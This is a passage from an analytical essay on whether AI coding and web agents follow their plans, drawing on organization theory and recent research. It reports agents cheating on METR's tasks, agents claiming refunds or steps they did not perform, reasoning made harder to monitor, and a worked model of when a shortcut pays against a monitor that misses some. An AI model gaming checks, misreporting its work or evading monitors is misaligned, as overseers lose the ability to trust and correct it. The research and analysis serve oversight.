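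Watching the work instead of the result avoids some of these problems, but the people enforcing the rule must know which practices are effective. Kox could see what her teachers were doing, so they could not satisfy her just by producing a number. But she still had to be right about which practices helped children learn. When managers lack this knowledge, as Wijen expects in opaque fields, close supervision can spread a bad method more thoroughly than neglect would.

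For this reason, an organization that starts to enforce a neglected rule needs some evidence of success that staff are not rewarded for producing. In Chicago, a low-stakes test showed that much of the younger pupils' gain did not carry over, and a supervised retest identified classrooms whose reported gains had not happened. The high-stakes scores alone would have suggested that the policy was working for everyone.

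## AI agents that are given a plan or write their own

To see whether teachers or surgeons followed a procedure, somebody had to sit in the classroom or film the operation. Checking is easier with an AI agent because the software that runs it can log every action. Researchers have begun to use these logs to measure plan adherence, which is how closely an agent's actions follow its plan in content and order.

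These agents use language models, programs that developers train to continue a text. A model on its own only produces more text, so developers connect it to other software, called a scaffold, that can act on what the model writes. The two work in a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, the task and a record of the run so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a command to open a file.
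3. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model writes a command that ends the run, or until it reaches a limit.

Developers often put a plan in an agent's instructions, where it is a few lines near the top of a text that keeps growing as file contents and error messages accumulate. The plan can make some actions more likely, but an ordinary scaffold doesn't check the model's next action against it. If the plan calls for a test before submission and the model writes the submit command without running one, the scaffold submits the work. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls such a plan only "advisory". Suchman said something similar about people's plans, but an agent's plan is advisory because of how the software works.

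### Scoring a run against its plan

Liu and colleagues studied SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software, with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real problems from open-source projects. SWE-agent's usual plan has four phases:

- Navigate: find and read the relevant code.
- Reproduce: write a new test that fails because of the fault.
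- Patch: edit the code to fix the fault.
- Validate: run that test again, and write others, to check the fix.

The researchers ran the agents under eight settings: the usual plan, no plan, the plan without reproduction, the plan without validation, the plan with runs of the project's existing tests added, the plan with a final summary added, the plan with patching moved before reproduction, and the usual plan repeated every five steps. They used 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from a harder set called SWE-bench Pro, for a total of 21,120 runs, including some repeats.

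A program assigned each action to a phase. Two of the researchers labeled 320 actions by hand and agreed almost perfectly with the program and with each other. The program's labels then went into three scores. If P is the set of planned phases and R is the set of phases that occur in the run, the scores are:

- Phase coverage = |P ∩ R| / |P|, the fraction of planned phases that occur at least once.
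- Phase order = L / |P|, where L is the largest number of planned phases whose first occurrences are in the planned order.
- Phase fidelity = |P| / |P ∪ R|, which falls when the agent does kinds of work outside the plan.

The overall score is the geometric mean, (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3), so a high score on one measure can't fully make up for a low score on another.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent navigated for three steps, patched the code at the fourth and submitted the patch, which did not solve the problem. It skipped two of the plan's four phases, reproduction and validation, so its coverage is 2/4 = 0.5. It carried out the other two in the right order, which gives an order score of 2/4 = 0.5. It did nothing outside the plan, so its fidelity is 4/4 = 1. Its overall score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

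Another run covered all four phases but started with reproduction at step 1 and didn't reach navigation until step 5. Patching followed at step 8 and validation at step 10. Three of the four phases were in the right order, so the order score is 3/4. The agent wrote a test before finding the relevant code, and had to keep changing the test.

Phase fidelity is narrower than a surgical team's fidelity to a checklist, because none of these scores measures how well the agent did the work. For example, one trivial test after the patch counts as validation. Good work can also lower the scores. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often took the sensible precaution of running the project's existing tests, but one extra kind of work lowers fidelity to 4/5 = 0.8.

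### Whether following the plan helped

With the usual plan, Devstral-small consistently went through the phases in order but added other work. DeepSeek-V3 often skipped phases but added almost no other work. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction phase, and DeepSeek-R1 adhered to the plan least overall.

Adherence to the plan was significantly higher in successful runs for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032). DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference (p = 0.60). For GPT-5 mini, adherence was slightly higher in unsuccessful runs, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.285). Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that following the plan helps all the agents, which is more than these results show.

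GPT-5 mini's result probably reflects the difficulty of the problems. The model tended to skip reproduction on easy ones and follow the plan more closely on hard ones, which it was less likely to solve. The Dutch surgical study had a similar bias in the opposite direction, because teams completed the checklist more often for patients who were less likely to die.

Changing the plan and rerunning the same problems gives better evidence about its effect. When the researchers removed the plan, all four models solved fewer problems. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which went through much the same phases without it. The drop was larger for the DeepSeek models, particularly DeepSeek-R1, which mostly went straight from navigation to patching when it had no plan. The DeepSeek models had followed the plan less closely than the other two models, so it seems to have improved their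 work in ways the adherence scores do not capture.

Overall, the models did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. When the plan left out only the step of reproducing the fault, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced faults less consistently than they did with no plan, and their success rates fell notably. The models may have skipped the step because an otherwise detailed plan didn't include it. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation.

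DeepSeek-R1's results are weaker evidence for this finding. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote commands in the wrong format on 349 problems and often ended the run early. The same thing happened on 413 problems when the researchers only added a final summary, so we can learn little from its failures about which steps a repair needs.

Sometimes the agents did better without the usual plan. After allowing for random variation between runs, the researchers found 16 problems that Devstral-small solved only without the plan, seven for DeepSeek-R1, and four for each of the other models. With the plan, the agents had written faulty reproduction tests and then repeatedly failed to make their patches pass them. Skipping the tests avoided this failure, although the models may also have seen some of the fixes during training.

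Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models solve more problems, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely. The other three followed it about as closely as before, so the reminders must have helped them in some other way, perhaps by bringing them back from irrelevant parts of the code.

### Plans that agents write themselves

SWE-agent's developers wrote the plan in that study. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that first wrote their own plan for each task and then worked in an ordinary loop with the plan in their instructions. The tasks were 134 simulated household chores from ALFWorld, 1,341 website tasks from Mind2Web, 204 website tasks from WebArena, and the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified.

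A program compared each plan with the agent's actions and counted the plan's structure as preserved only if every step it could check occurred in the declared order. Other actions could occur between those steps. The table shows the percentage of runs that met this standard. The last two columns give the range across the three models for plans of different lengths.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
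|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 | 36.5–49.6 | 0–1.2 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 | 24.8–39.2 | 8.6–12.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 | 13.3–25.6 | 5.6–21.2 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 | 59.1–68.7 | 18.4–52.3 |

On three of the four benchmarks, every model preserved its plan in fewer than half of its runs. The paper's summary gives a range of 22 to 45 percent for those three, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1 percent on SWE-bench. The paper's text also gives higher figures for WebArena than its table does.

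Agents preserved longer plans less often, but some decline is expected because a plan counted as preserved only if the agent carried out every step. An agent that carries out each step 80 percent of the time will complete 41 percent of four-step plans and 21 percent of seven-step plans. DeepSeek's household results are close to what such constant reliability would predict, falling from 36.7 percent for plans of four or five steps to 21.4 percent for plans of six or seven. Gemma's fell from 49.6 to 4.8 percent, though constant reliability would predict a fall to only about 36 percent. Some of the extra decline may have come from the tasks, since longer plans probably went with harder tasks and each agent could take only 24 actions.

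Judging whether a run preserved its plan is also hard. Two people independently judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on 71 of them. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.35, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34).

It can be hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. In one run, the plan was to take a pillow to the sofa and then fetch a second one. At the armchair, the agent issued commands to take both pillows, delivered one, and then went back for the other. It carried out all the planned steps in order, but one could reasonably say that it had first tried something else. The percentages are therefore rough, though the gap on the first three benchmarks is large enough that it would probably remain under a somewhat different standard.

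Oota and colleagues also had a language model rate the household plans from 0 to 3. The plans that DeepSeek wrote for the ordinary loop averaged 2.84, but the agent completed only 48 percent of the tasks. In every group of runs they checked, the correlation between a plan's rating and task success was no stronger than 0.18. Nearly all the plans in some groups scored well, so those ratings varied too little to show much correlation with success. Even so, an overseer who approves a plan because it looks good may still know little about whether the agent will succeed.

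### Software that enforces the plan

Developers can also build the plan into the scaffold. Oota and colleagues wrote four such scaffolds, which they call executors, each matched to a type of plan. The predefined executor follows a fixed list of steps. The sequential executor carries out one step at a time and revises the remaining steps after each result. The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals and assigns them to separate workers. The search executor tries several complete plans, each from a fresh start, and has a language model choose the best attempt. Because the scaffold controls the order of the steps, the researchers treated these runs as faithful by design and did not score them.

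The table gives the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed. In the third column of results, the model chose a type of plan for each task and the scaffold used the matching executor. The last column shows the result for the most successful executor when the researchers used the same one for every task.

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan as text only | Executor matched to the model's choice | Best single executor |
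|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 (search) |

Adding a plan as text made little difference, while using the best executor often made a large one. The other models also improved on ALFWorld, from 54.0 to 79.6 percent for Qwen and from 15.3 to 60.0 percent for Gemma. But the best executor was picked by its results on these same tasks, so the last column somewhat overstates the benefit. The models' own choices of plan type suited individual tasks no better than random choices with the same overall frequencies.

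The executors also differed in much more than whether the agent followed its plan. The search executor typically made three or four attempts at a task. To check whether the extra attempts explained its advantage, the researchers gave the ordinary agent three attempts at each task and had the same judge pick the best one. The search executor still did better, by 12 to 38 percentage points on ALFWorld and 15 to 23 on WebArena. The extra attempts therefore don't explain all of its advantage, but the rest could just as well come from comparing whole plans or starting over as from keeping to any one plan.

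The predefined executor comes closest to testing adherence alone, because it holds the agent to its first plan. With DeepSeek, it completed 55.6 percent of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 48.0 percent when the plan was only text. On SWE-bench the two were nearly equal (37.2 percent with the enforced plan and 36.0 percent with the text plan), and on WebArena the enforced plan did worse (37.2 percent compared with 47.2 percent). With Gemma, enforcing the plan made a much larger difference on ALFWorld, raising completion from 15.3 to 51.5 percent. Holding an agent to its plan can therefore help a lot or do harm, depending on the model and the task.

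Milder enforcement lets the agent choose its actions but blocks certain violations. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) added a monitor to SWE-agent that checks each action before the scaffold carries it out. It can stop the agent from patching before locating the fault, finishing without a patch, or submitting before validation. It also detects repetition and long periods without progress. After a set number of blocked actions in a row, the monitor lets the next one through so the run doesn't stall.

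With the monitor, success rose by 5.0 to 15.2 percentage points across three models and two benchmarks. But a stronger model also gave the agent advice whenever the monitor found a problem. On SWE-bench Pro, a version that replaced this advice with fixed messages gained only 1.7 to 5.8 points, compared with 5.5 to 15.2 for the full system. Even the smaller gain includes the effect of the messages, so the effect of blocking alone is uncertain.

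The same paper describes a plan that an agent would have done better to ignore. An advisor model in a competing system wrote a plan that sent the agent to a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended without a patch, although it had solved the same problem under the usual plan.

### Newer models and everyday use

None of the models in these studies was among the strongest of late 2026. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, by having them build browser games from scratch. A typical build took about a thousand model calls. The researchers divided each run into quarters, sampled actions from each, and had a language model judge whether each action followed the plan the agent had made before it started coding.

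On the largest tasks, all of GPT-6 Astra's sampled actions followed the plan. GPT-6.1 Sol's share fell from 100 percent in the first half to 91.4 percent in the last quarter, and Kimi K3's ended at 98.6 percent. Most of GPT-6.1 Sol's departures from the plan served the goal, typically because somebody had approved more work after the agent wrote the plan.

These results look much better than the earlier ones, but they come from a different measure. If an agent carries out seven of a plan's ten steps and does nothing else, every action follows the plan, so this measure would give 100 percent. Oota and colleagues' program would classify the same plan as not preserved. The newer models may well be better at following plans, but researchers would have to apply the same measure to old and new models to find out.

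Some of the violations Bai and colleagues found involved starting work without permission, such as writing code when the instructions were only to plan. Following the plan closely also didn't guarantee a good game. Kimi K3 stayed close to its plan, but players preferred its games least of the four systems tested.

There is less evidence from ordinary use. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 6,541 changes that coding agents had made in real projects against developers' standing instructions, such as which tests to run. Agents complied more often than not, but the instructions divided sharply into ones they followed consistently and ones they almost never followed. If agents forgot instructions at random, they would probably have followed more of them only some of the time, although an instruction that applied to only one or two changes could hardly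 show that pattern. These instructions are general rules for a project, not plans for a task, so compliance with them is only indirect evidence of whether agents follow plans.

None of these studies measured how often agents depart from an endorsed plan, one that an overseer has approved before the agent acts. The nearest evidence is users' complaints. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 6,623 reported failures in Reddit posts. They counted it as a failure when an agent did a task in a way the user had not expected, for example by going beyond the request or taking a consequential action without approval. These reports show that agents depart from what users expect, but not how often, because people tend to post about memorable failures. What a user expected is also not always a plan the user had approved.

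### Why agents depart from their plans

Long runs may weaken a plan's influence, because its few lines become a smaller share of the text the model is processing. If so, reminders should restore adherence, but in *From Plan to Action* they clearly did so for only one of the four models. The agents that built games also mostly kept to their plans for hours, so long runs don't always weaken a plan's influence, at least in newer models.

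There is better evidence that habits from training explain the departures. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the fault, whether it had the usual plan or none. Devstral-small kept reproducing the fault before patching it, even when the plan put patching first. Both agents did what they would have done without instructions, and how far they departed from the plan depended on how much it differed from that behavior.

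Poor plans are a third possible cause. An agent may depart from a plan when it meets something the plan didn't allow for, as Xerox's technicians did. This could explain why a fixed plan did badly on WebArena, where a page may not contain what the agent expected. It is a weaker explanation for the household tasks, in which agents often failed to keep to plans that a judge had rated highly.

Outcome training, which rewards a model's final results and not the steps that led to them, could be one source of the habits. Liu and colleagues speculate that short-term reward explains some of DeepSeek-R1's failures. Neither they nor Oota and colleagues varied outcome training while keeping the rest of a model's training the same, so their results cannot show that it causes the departures.

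## Whether the organizational account fits models trained on results

The organizational cases suggest that outcome training could weaken a model's adherence to an endorsed plan. The inference has four premises:

1. An overseer approves a plan before the model acts.
2. The model's reward in training depends mainly on results.
3. Departing from the plan sometimes produces better results.
4. The record of whether the model followed the plan can differ from what it did.

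In outcome training, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If attempts that skip a planned step score higher on average, the model will tend to skip that step more often. If the record still lists the step as done, the overseer won't know to object.

The closest human parallel to a model trained on results is the Paris Metro workshop, where a bonus based partly on output led two teams of repairers to favor quick jobs. The repairers were responding to pressure to produce results, and would have done so without any outside audience. A company that announces a share buyback to please investors is a weaker parallel because it is acting for such an audience.

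Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion could be false, because the premises may hold at different times. Reward shapes a model during training, perhaps on tasks for which nobody has approved a plan, whereas an overseer approves plans when the model is in use. The conclusion follows only if a model that has learned to take whichever route scores best keeps doing so after a person has approved a particular route. The studies of plan adherence did not test this.

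### When a shortcut pays

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the premises interact. Suppose a model succeeds 70 percent of the time when it follows the plan and 78 percent of the time when it takes a shortcut. It receives a reward of 1 for success and another 0.1 if a monitor records that it followed the plan. The monitor always records compliance when the model follows the plan, but it also wrongly records a fraction q of the shortcuts as compliant.

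- Following the plan earns 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80 on average.
- Taking the shortcut earns 0.78 + 0.1q on average.

The shortcut earns more when 0.78 + 0.1q > 0.80, or q > 0.2. So even if a monitor catches three-quarters of the shortcuts (q = 0.25), the shortcut still earns slightly more, 0.805 compared with 0.80.

More generally, if d is the shortcut's advantage in success rate and b is the bonus for recorded adherence, the threshold is 1 − d/b. The table shows how changing one part of the example affects the threshold.

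| Change to the example | The shortcut earns more if the monitor misses over |
|---|---|
| None | 20% of shortcuts |
| The bonus is 0.2 | 60% |
| The bonus is 0.05 | It earns more even if the monitor misses none |
| The shortcut succeeds 72% of the time | 80% |
| Success earns 1 only with recorded adherence, and there is no separate bonus | About 90% |

A larger bonus for compliance makes shortcuts less attractive, but it also increases the reward for making a shortcut look compliant. If the model writes its own report, training could make the report look more compliant without improving the model's conduct.

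The calculation leaves out the fact that training can reward a shortcut only if the model tries it, so a shortcut that would earn more reward may go undiscovered. It also treats all tasks alike. Suppose the shortcut succeeds 90 percent of the time on half the tasks and 66 percent on the other half, which still averages 78 percent. On the first half it earns at least 0.90, so it beats the plan even if the monitor catches every case. On the second half it earns at most 0.76 and never beats the plan. A model that could tell the tasks apart would do best to take the shortcut only on the first half, however good the monitor was.

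The calculation doesn't include harm either. If the skipped step guards against a rare disaster, the average reward may barely reflect the step's value. But the shortcut may also be a sensible response to a bad plan, as when the Xerox technician changed the toner.

### Scores that depend on catching shortcuts

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task disallowed, to get a better score.

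| How METR scored attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. Still, the gap between the first and last rows is good evidence that disallowed methods can greatly raise a score when nobody penalizes them. A developer who trained a model on such scores without detecting the cheating would reward the model for cheating.

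The tests do not show that outcome training taught Sol to cheat, because METR tested a finished model and did not vary its training. METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. Breaking a task's rules is not quite the same as departing from an endorsed plan, though in both cases the model gets its result by a route the overseer has ruled out.

An agent can also get a legitimate result while breaking rules along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined this with τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. The usual score reflects whether the agent completed the task. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 read the full transcripts and make six further checks:

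- The agent respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.
- Its actions followed company policy.
- It described the policy accurately.
- It had done what it claimed to have done.
- It reported data accurately.

Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and type of customer. No model completed the task and passed every check in all four attempts more than 24 percent of the time.

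These percentages overstate how often agents broke a procedure, because an unanswered question or a single inaccurate statement in a long conversation also disqualified a run. GPT-5 was also one of the three models tested, so it judged its own runs. A manual review of 131 cases found faults in τ-bench itself, including tasks that did not account for legitimate solutions.

But comparing claims with actions is useful, because it can reveal the same mismatch that cameras recorded in the Copenhagen operating room. An agent that tells a customer it has issued a refund when it hasn't leaves a false record of its own work. An overseer could detect this by checking the log of actions, but not by reading only the agent's messages.

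### What outcome training does to stated reasoning

Researchers have to compare models trained in different ways to find out whether training on results causes such mismatches. The most relevant experiments study the reasoning that many models write before they answer. An overseer may treat this reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer, but rewarding only the answer does not directly train the model to make that record accurate.

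*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a training task in which a model's record of its work could be plainly false. The model receives code with a bug and some tests, and earns its reward by returning code that passes them. It can do this without fixing the bug by writing a table of the right outputs for the tests. The study looks for models that do this while their reasoning describes a real analysis of the bug. It measures how often models write such tables separately from how often their reasoning reveals it, which is sensible because training could change one rate without the other.

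Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's reasoning affected its answers. They cut the reasoning short after each token, a small piece of text, and calculated how likely the model already was to give its final answer. If p_k is that probability after k tokens and p_T is the probability after all T of them, the score is:

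(1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS measures how far apart the two probabilities are, and it is zero when they are equal. If a model is 95 percent likely to give its answer when it starts reasoning, and stays at 95 percent throughout, the score is zero even if the reasoning looks thorough, because the reasoning did not change the probability.

Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only the answers. Training improved accuracy, but the reasoning came to matter less on 19 of the 40. On 17, it also became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

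This is not necessarily concealment. When the researchers trained models to answer directly, without reasoning, those models did about as well on the puzzles where the reasoning had ended up unimportant and uninformative. The reasoning on those puzzles was more like a form that nobody needs to do the job.

Two fairly simple changes helped. Training the model on a stronger model's explanations before the outcome training raised the average score for importance from about 0.05 to about 0.4 on eight of the worst puzzles, using 64 examples, and accuracy rose too. Including the importance or clarity of the reasoning in the reward improved both without reducing accuracy. So, at least in small models, outcome training need not have this effect if developers also reward qualities of the reasoning that the results don't measure.

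*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested models' reasoning by inserting a flawed argument into it. A model passed if its text was coherent both with and without the insertion, and if the insertion changed its reasoning or answer. It could reject the argument, but it had to identify the flaw. A model that silently corrected the error and gave the right answer failed, much like a technician who rightly departs from the manual but records having followed it.

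The table shows the percentage of cases that different versions of two models passed. In supervised training, a model learns to imitate written examples.

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Supervised training | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reward-based training | 58.7 | Not tested |
| Supervised, then reward-based training | 46.3 | 50.9 |

Adding reward-based training to supervised training lowered the pass rate by about 14 points for MiMo and 10 for Olmo. According to Han and colleagues, such rewards mostly depend on correct answers and surface format. But MiMo did almost as well with reward-based training alone as with no further training, so the reward does not lower the pass rate by itself. That comparison is uncertain because the test includes only cases where the flawed argument contradicts the model's own view, and these were less common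 for the version of MiMo trained only with rewards.

Han and colleagues also took a reward for step-by-step reasoning from a public training program and applied it to the output of four DeepSeek models. The reward averaged 0.63 for coherent outputs and 0.67 for incoherent ones. Similarly, if a monitor couldn't tell whether a plan had been followed, the bonus for recorded adherence would add to every score without favoring the conduct it was supposed to encourage.

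All of these experiments used small models and mostly short problems, and none involved an approved plan. They support the premise that training a model on outcomes can lead its account of its work to diverge from what it did. They are much weaker evidence of what a large agent will do with a plan that a person has approved.

OpenAI has reported a related change in a much larger model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. The company also found that models of this class can sometimes evade monitoring when testers push them to. Yet it rates Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

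This weakens any simple version of the inference, because conduct seems to have improved while the record became less informative. OpenAI does not attribute the change in Astra's reasoning to outcome training. It says it also improved how it grades models during reinforcement learning, so results may not have been the only thing it rewarded. The flags are harder to interpret, because if they depended partly on what the model wrote in its reasoning, a model that revealed less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved the same.

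METR had raised this problem in June. Sol's visible misbehavior partly reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI could detect worse misbehavior. If later models visibly misbehaved much less, METR would worry that training had taught them to avoid detection. It approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against what models write in their reasoning. In the calculation, penalizing a model for admitting to a shortcut could raise q without making the shortcut less common.

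### Where the comparison breaks down

Meyer and Rowan explained decoupling by an organization's need for legitimacy. A model's records can diverge from its work even if the model doesn't seek legitimacy, because training can favor records that look compliant when such records have come with higher reward. The company using the model may still want legitimacy. A bank that keeps a file of approved plans to show its regulator, for example, has a reason to keep the file whether or not its agents follow the plans. Meyer and Rowan's account may therefore fit the bank better than the model.

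Models also have no careers or unions. The nurse who ticked a box for a check nobody had made may have been avoiding trouble with her manager. The specialists in Tilcsik's study who turned a paper budget into a real one could do so partly because they rose within the agency. An agent that reads its instructions too literally can slow work down as much as employees working to rule, but it isn't bargaining, so the remedy is a clearer instruction or different training rather than a concession.

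Habits also spread differently among models than among workers. At a refinery, departures from procedure can spread from one crew to the next as people see that they did no harm. A model in use usually stays the same until its developers retrain it, though notes saved from earlier runs can carry a habit forward. But retraining can change every copy at once. If a new version tends to skip validation, it may do so for all its users from the day of its release, and an overseer who trusts it because of the old version's record would have no warning.

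Overseers have a large advantage over managers because they can rerun an agent on the same task and log every action, which lets them estimate q. Suppose a reviewer compares the logs of 200 random runs with the monitor's records and finds 40 shortcuts, 12 of which the monitor had recorded as compliant. The estimate of q is 12/40, or 30 percent, above the example's threshold of 20 percent. The overseers would then know that the reward favored the shortcut and could change the reward before training continued.

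However, logs help only if somebody reads them, and at Texas City nobody read the start-up data. Reviewers also have to recognize shortcuts, which may be difficult in a run with thousands of actions.

### Organization theory applied to agents

Despite these differences, some researchers want to design AI agents using ideas from the study of organizations. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares firms with systems of AI agents. Contracts and the balance of risk and reward shape incentives in a firm, while a reward function shapes them in a system of agents. Directors oversee the firm, and the creators of the agent platform oversee the agents. The principles have to be "machine-compatible" because language models lack human experience and do not keep to an assigned role consistently over long exchanges.

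Xian and colleagues call a principle constructive if a system performs better with it, on average over a set of tasks, than with some baseline principle. Whether a principle qualifies depends heavily on how one measures performance. If the measure counts only completed tasks, a rule that made agents carry out every safety check would not qualify unless the agents also completed more tasks. Designers who value adherence would have to include it in the measure.

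*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) borrows the separation of duties from human organizations, where the person who does the work is not the one who checks it. Human organizations rely largely on rules to keep the roles apart, but software can do so by restricting which files each agent can read. In Waites's document-writing system, one agent drafts a text, a second checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. Of the drafts it reviewed over 474 tasks, the checking agent classified 52 percent as fabricated.

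This separation addresses the problem of false records fairly directly, because an agent that can't write the compliance record can't improve its score by misreporting. Unlike the nurse with the surgical checklist, the checking agent doesn't need the cooperation of the agent it checks. The evidence is limited, though, because Waites did not compare the system with one that lacked the separation. All the agents also used models from one family, so the checker may have shared some of the writer's blind spots.

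*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing agents' payoffs during deployment so that compliance is their best option. A "governance graph" would specify who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how to record and review the evidence. In the calculation, changing the payoffs would mean catching more shortcuts or adding a penalty for those caught.

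Pierucci and colleagues base their proposal on stronger claims than the inference needs, including that capable models can acquire goals of their own and treat safety rules as non-binding. The proposal also faces a practical difficulty because remembering a past fine can deter a person, but a penalty affects a model only if developers use it in training or the model takes account of it in the text it is processing. The theory's prediction about how agents respond to sanctions therefore needs testing on each model.

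Others warn that the language of organizations can mislead. The computer scientist Canhui Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls groups of agents a "partial organizational analogue". Like people in organizations, the agents divide work, repeat routines and pass tasks to one another. But prompts, stored memory, tools and permissions sustain these patterns, not motivation, identity or trust. A reviewing agent reviews because of its instructions and permissions, and has no professional reputation to protect.

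The word "committee", for example, suggests several independent judgments. If three independent reviewers each miss a fault 20 percent of the time, all three will miss it 0.8 percent of the time. Three copies of one model might all miss it close to 20 percent of the time, because they can share the same weakness. In simulations and some runs with real models, Liu found that arrangements copied from human organizations often did worse when they added discussions among agents prone to the same errors or handoffs that lost information. The simulated results depend on assumptions about how much such losses hurt performance, but the risk of shared errors exists whatever those assumptions are.

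Liu's warning also applies to describing a model's behavior as decoupling. An overseer can establish that a test recorded as run by an agent does not appear in the log. The mismatch alone can't support the further claim that it arose because the agent was keeping up appearances.

### Plans as evidence of thought

Before an agent acts, the overseer has only the plan to judge. A detailed plan from an engineer is some evidence that the engineer has thought about the job, because it would be hard to write otherwise. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, argue that cheap generated text weakens evidence of this kind. They use "decoupling" in a different sense, for the separation of a text from the human activity that used to produce it. They distinguish three reasons why that activity can matter:

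- It can be evidence of something hard to observe, as when a carefully tailored application suggests real interest.
- It can form a skill or a judgment, as when a judge who has to write out reasons deliberates more carefully.
- It can give the text its status, as when a will has legal effect only if someone made it by the proper procedure.

Their examples mostly concern people's writing, but the argument extends to agents' plans. A polished plan from a model is weaker evidence that the task will succeed than the same plan from an engineer, because the model can produce one in seconds for a task it will fail. DeepSeek often did this in the household tests. Writing a plan might still improve an agent's later work, as it can improve a person's, but there was little sign of this in those tests.

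The organizational account fits these models best when it treats the plan as an authorization. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour describe how President Obama authorized a machine to sign a bill in 2011 while he was abroad. The White House relied on a legal opinion that a president may delegate the signing but not the decision. An overseer can likewise let a model write the plan and still be the one who approves it. But if the overseer approves plans without reading them, the record shows a decision that nobody really made.

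Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect some institutions to respond to easily generated text by judging only the finished product. A journal that can't tell how much of a paper its authors wrote may decide that it doesn't matter. Overseers of AI agents could likewise ignore plans and judge only results. If developers then trained models on those judgments, reward would depend even more on results. The journal can't watch its authors work, but overseers can compare an agent's plan with the log of what it did, so they have less excuse for ignoring the plan.
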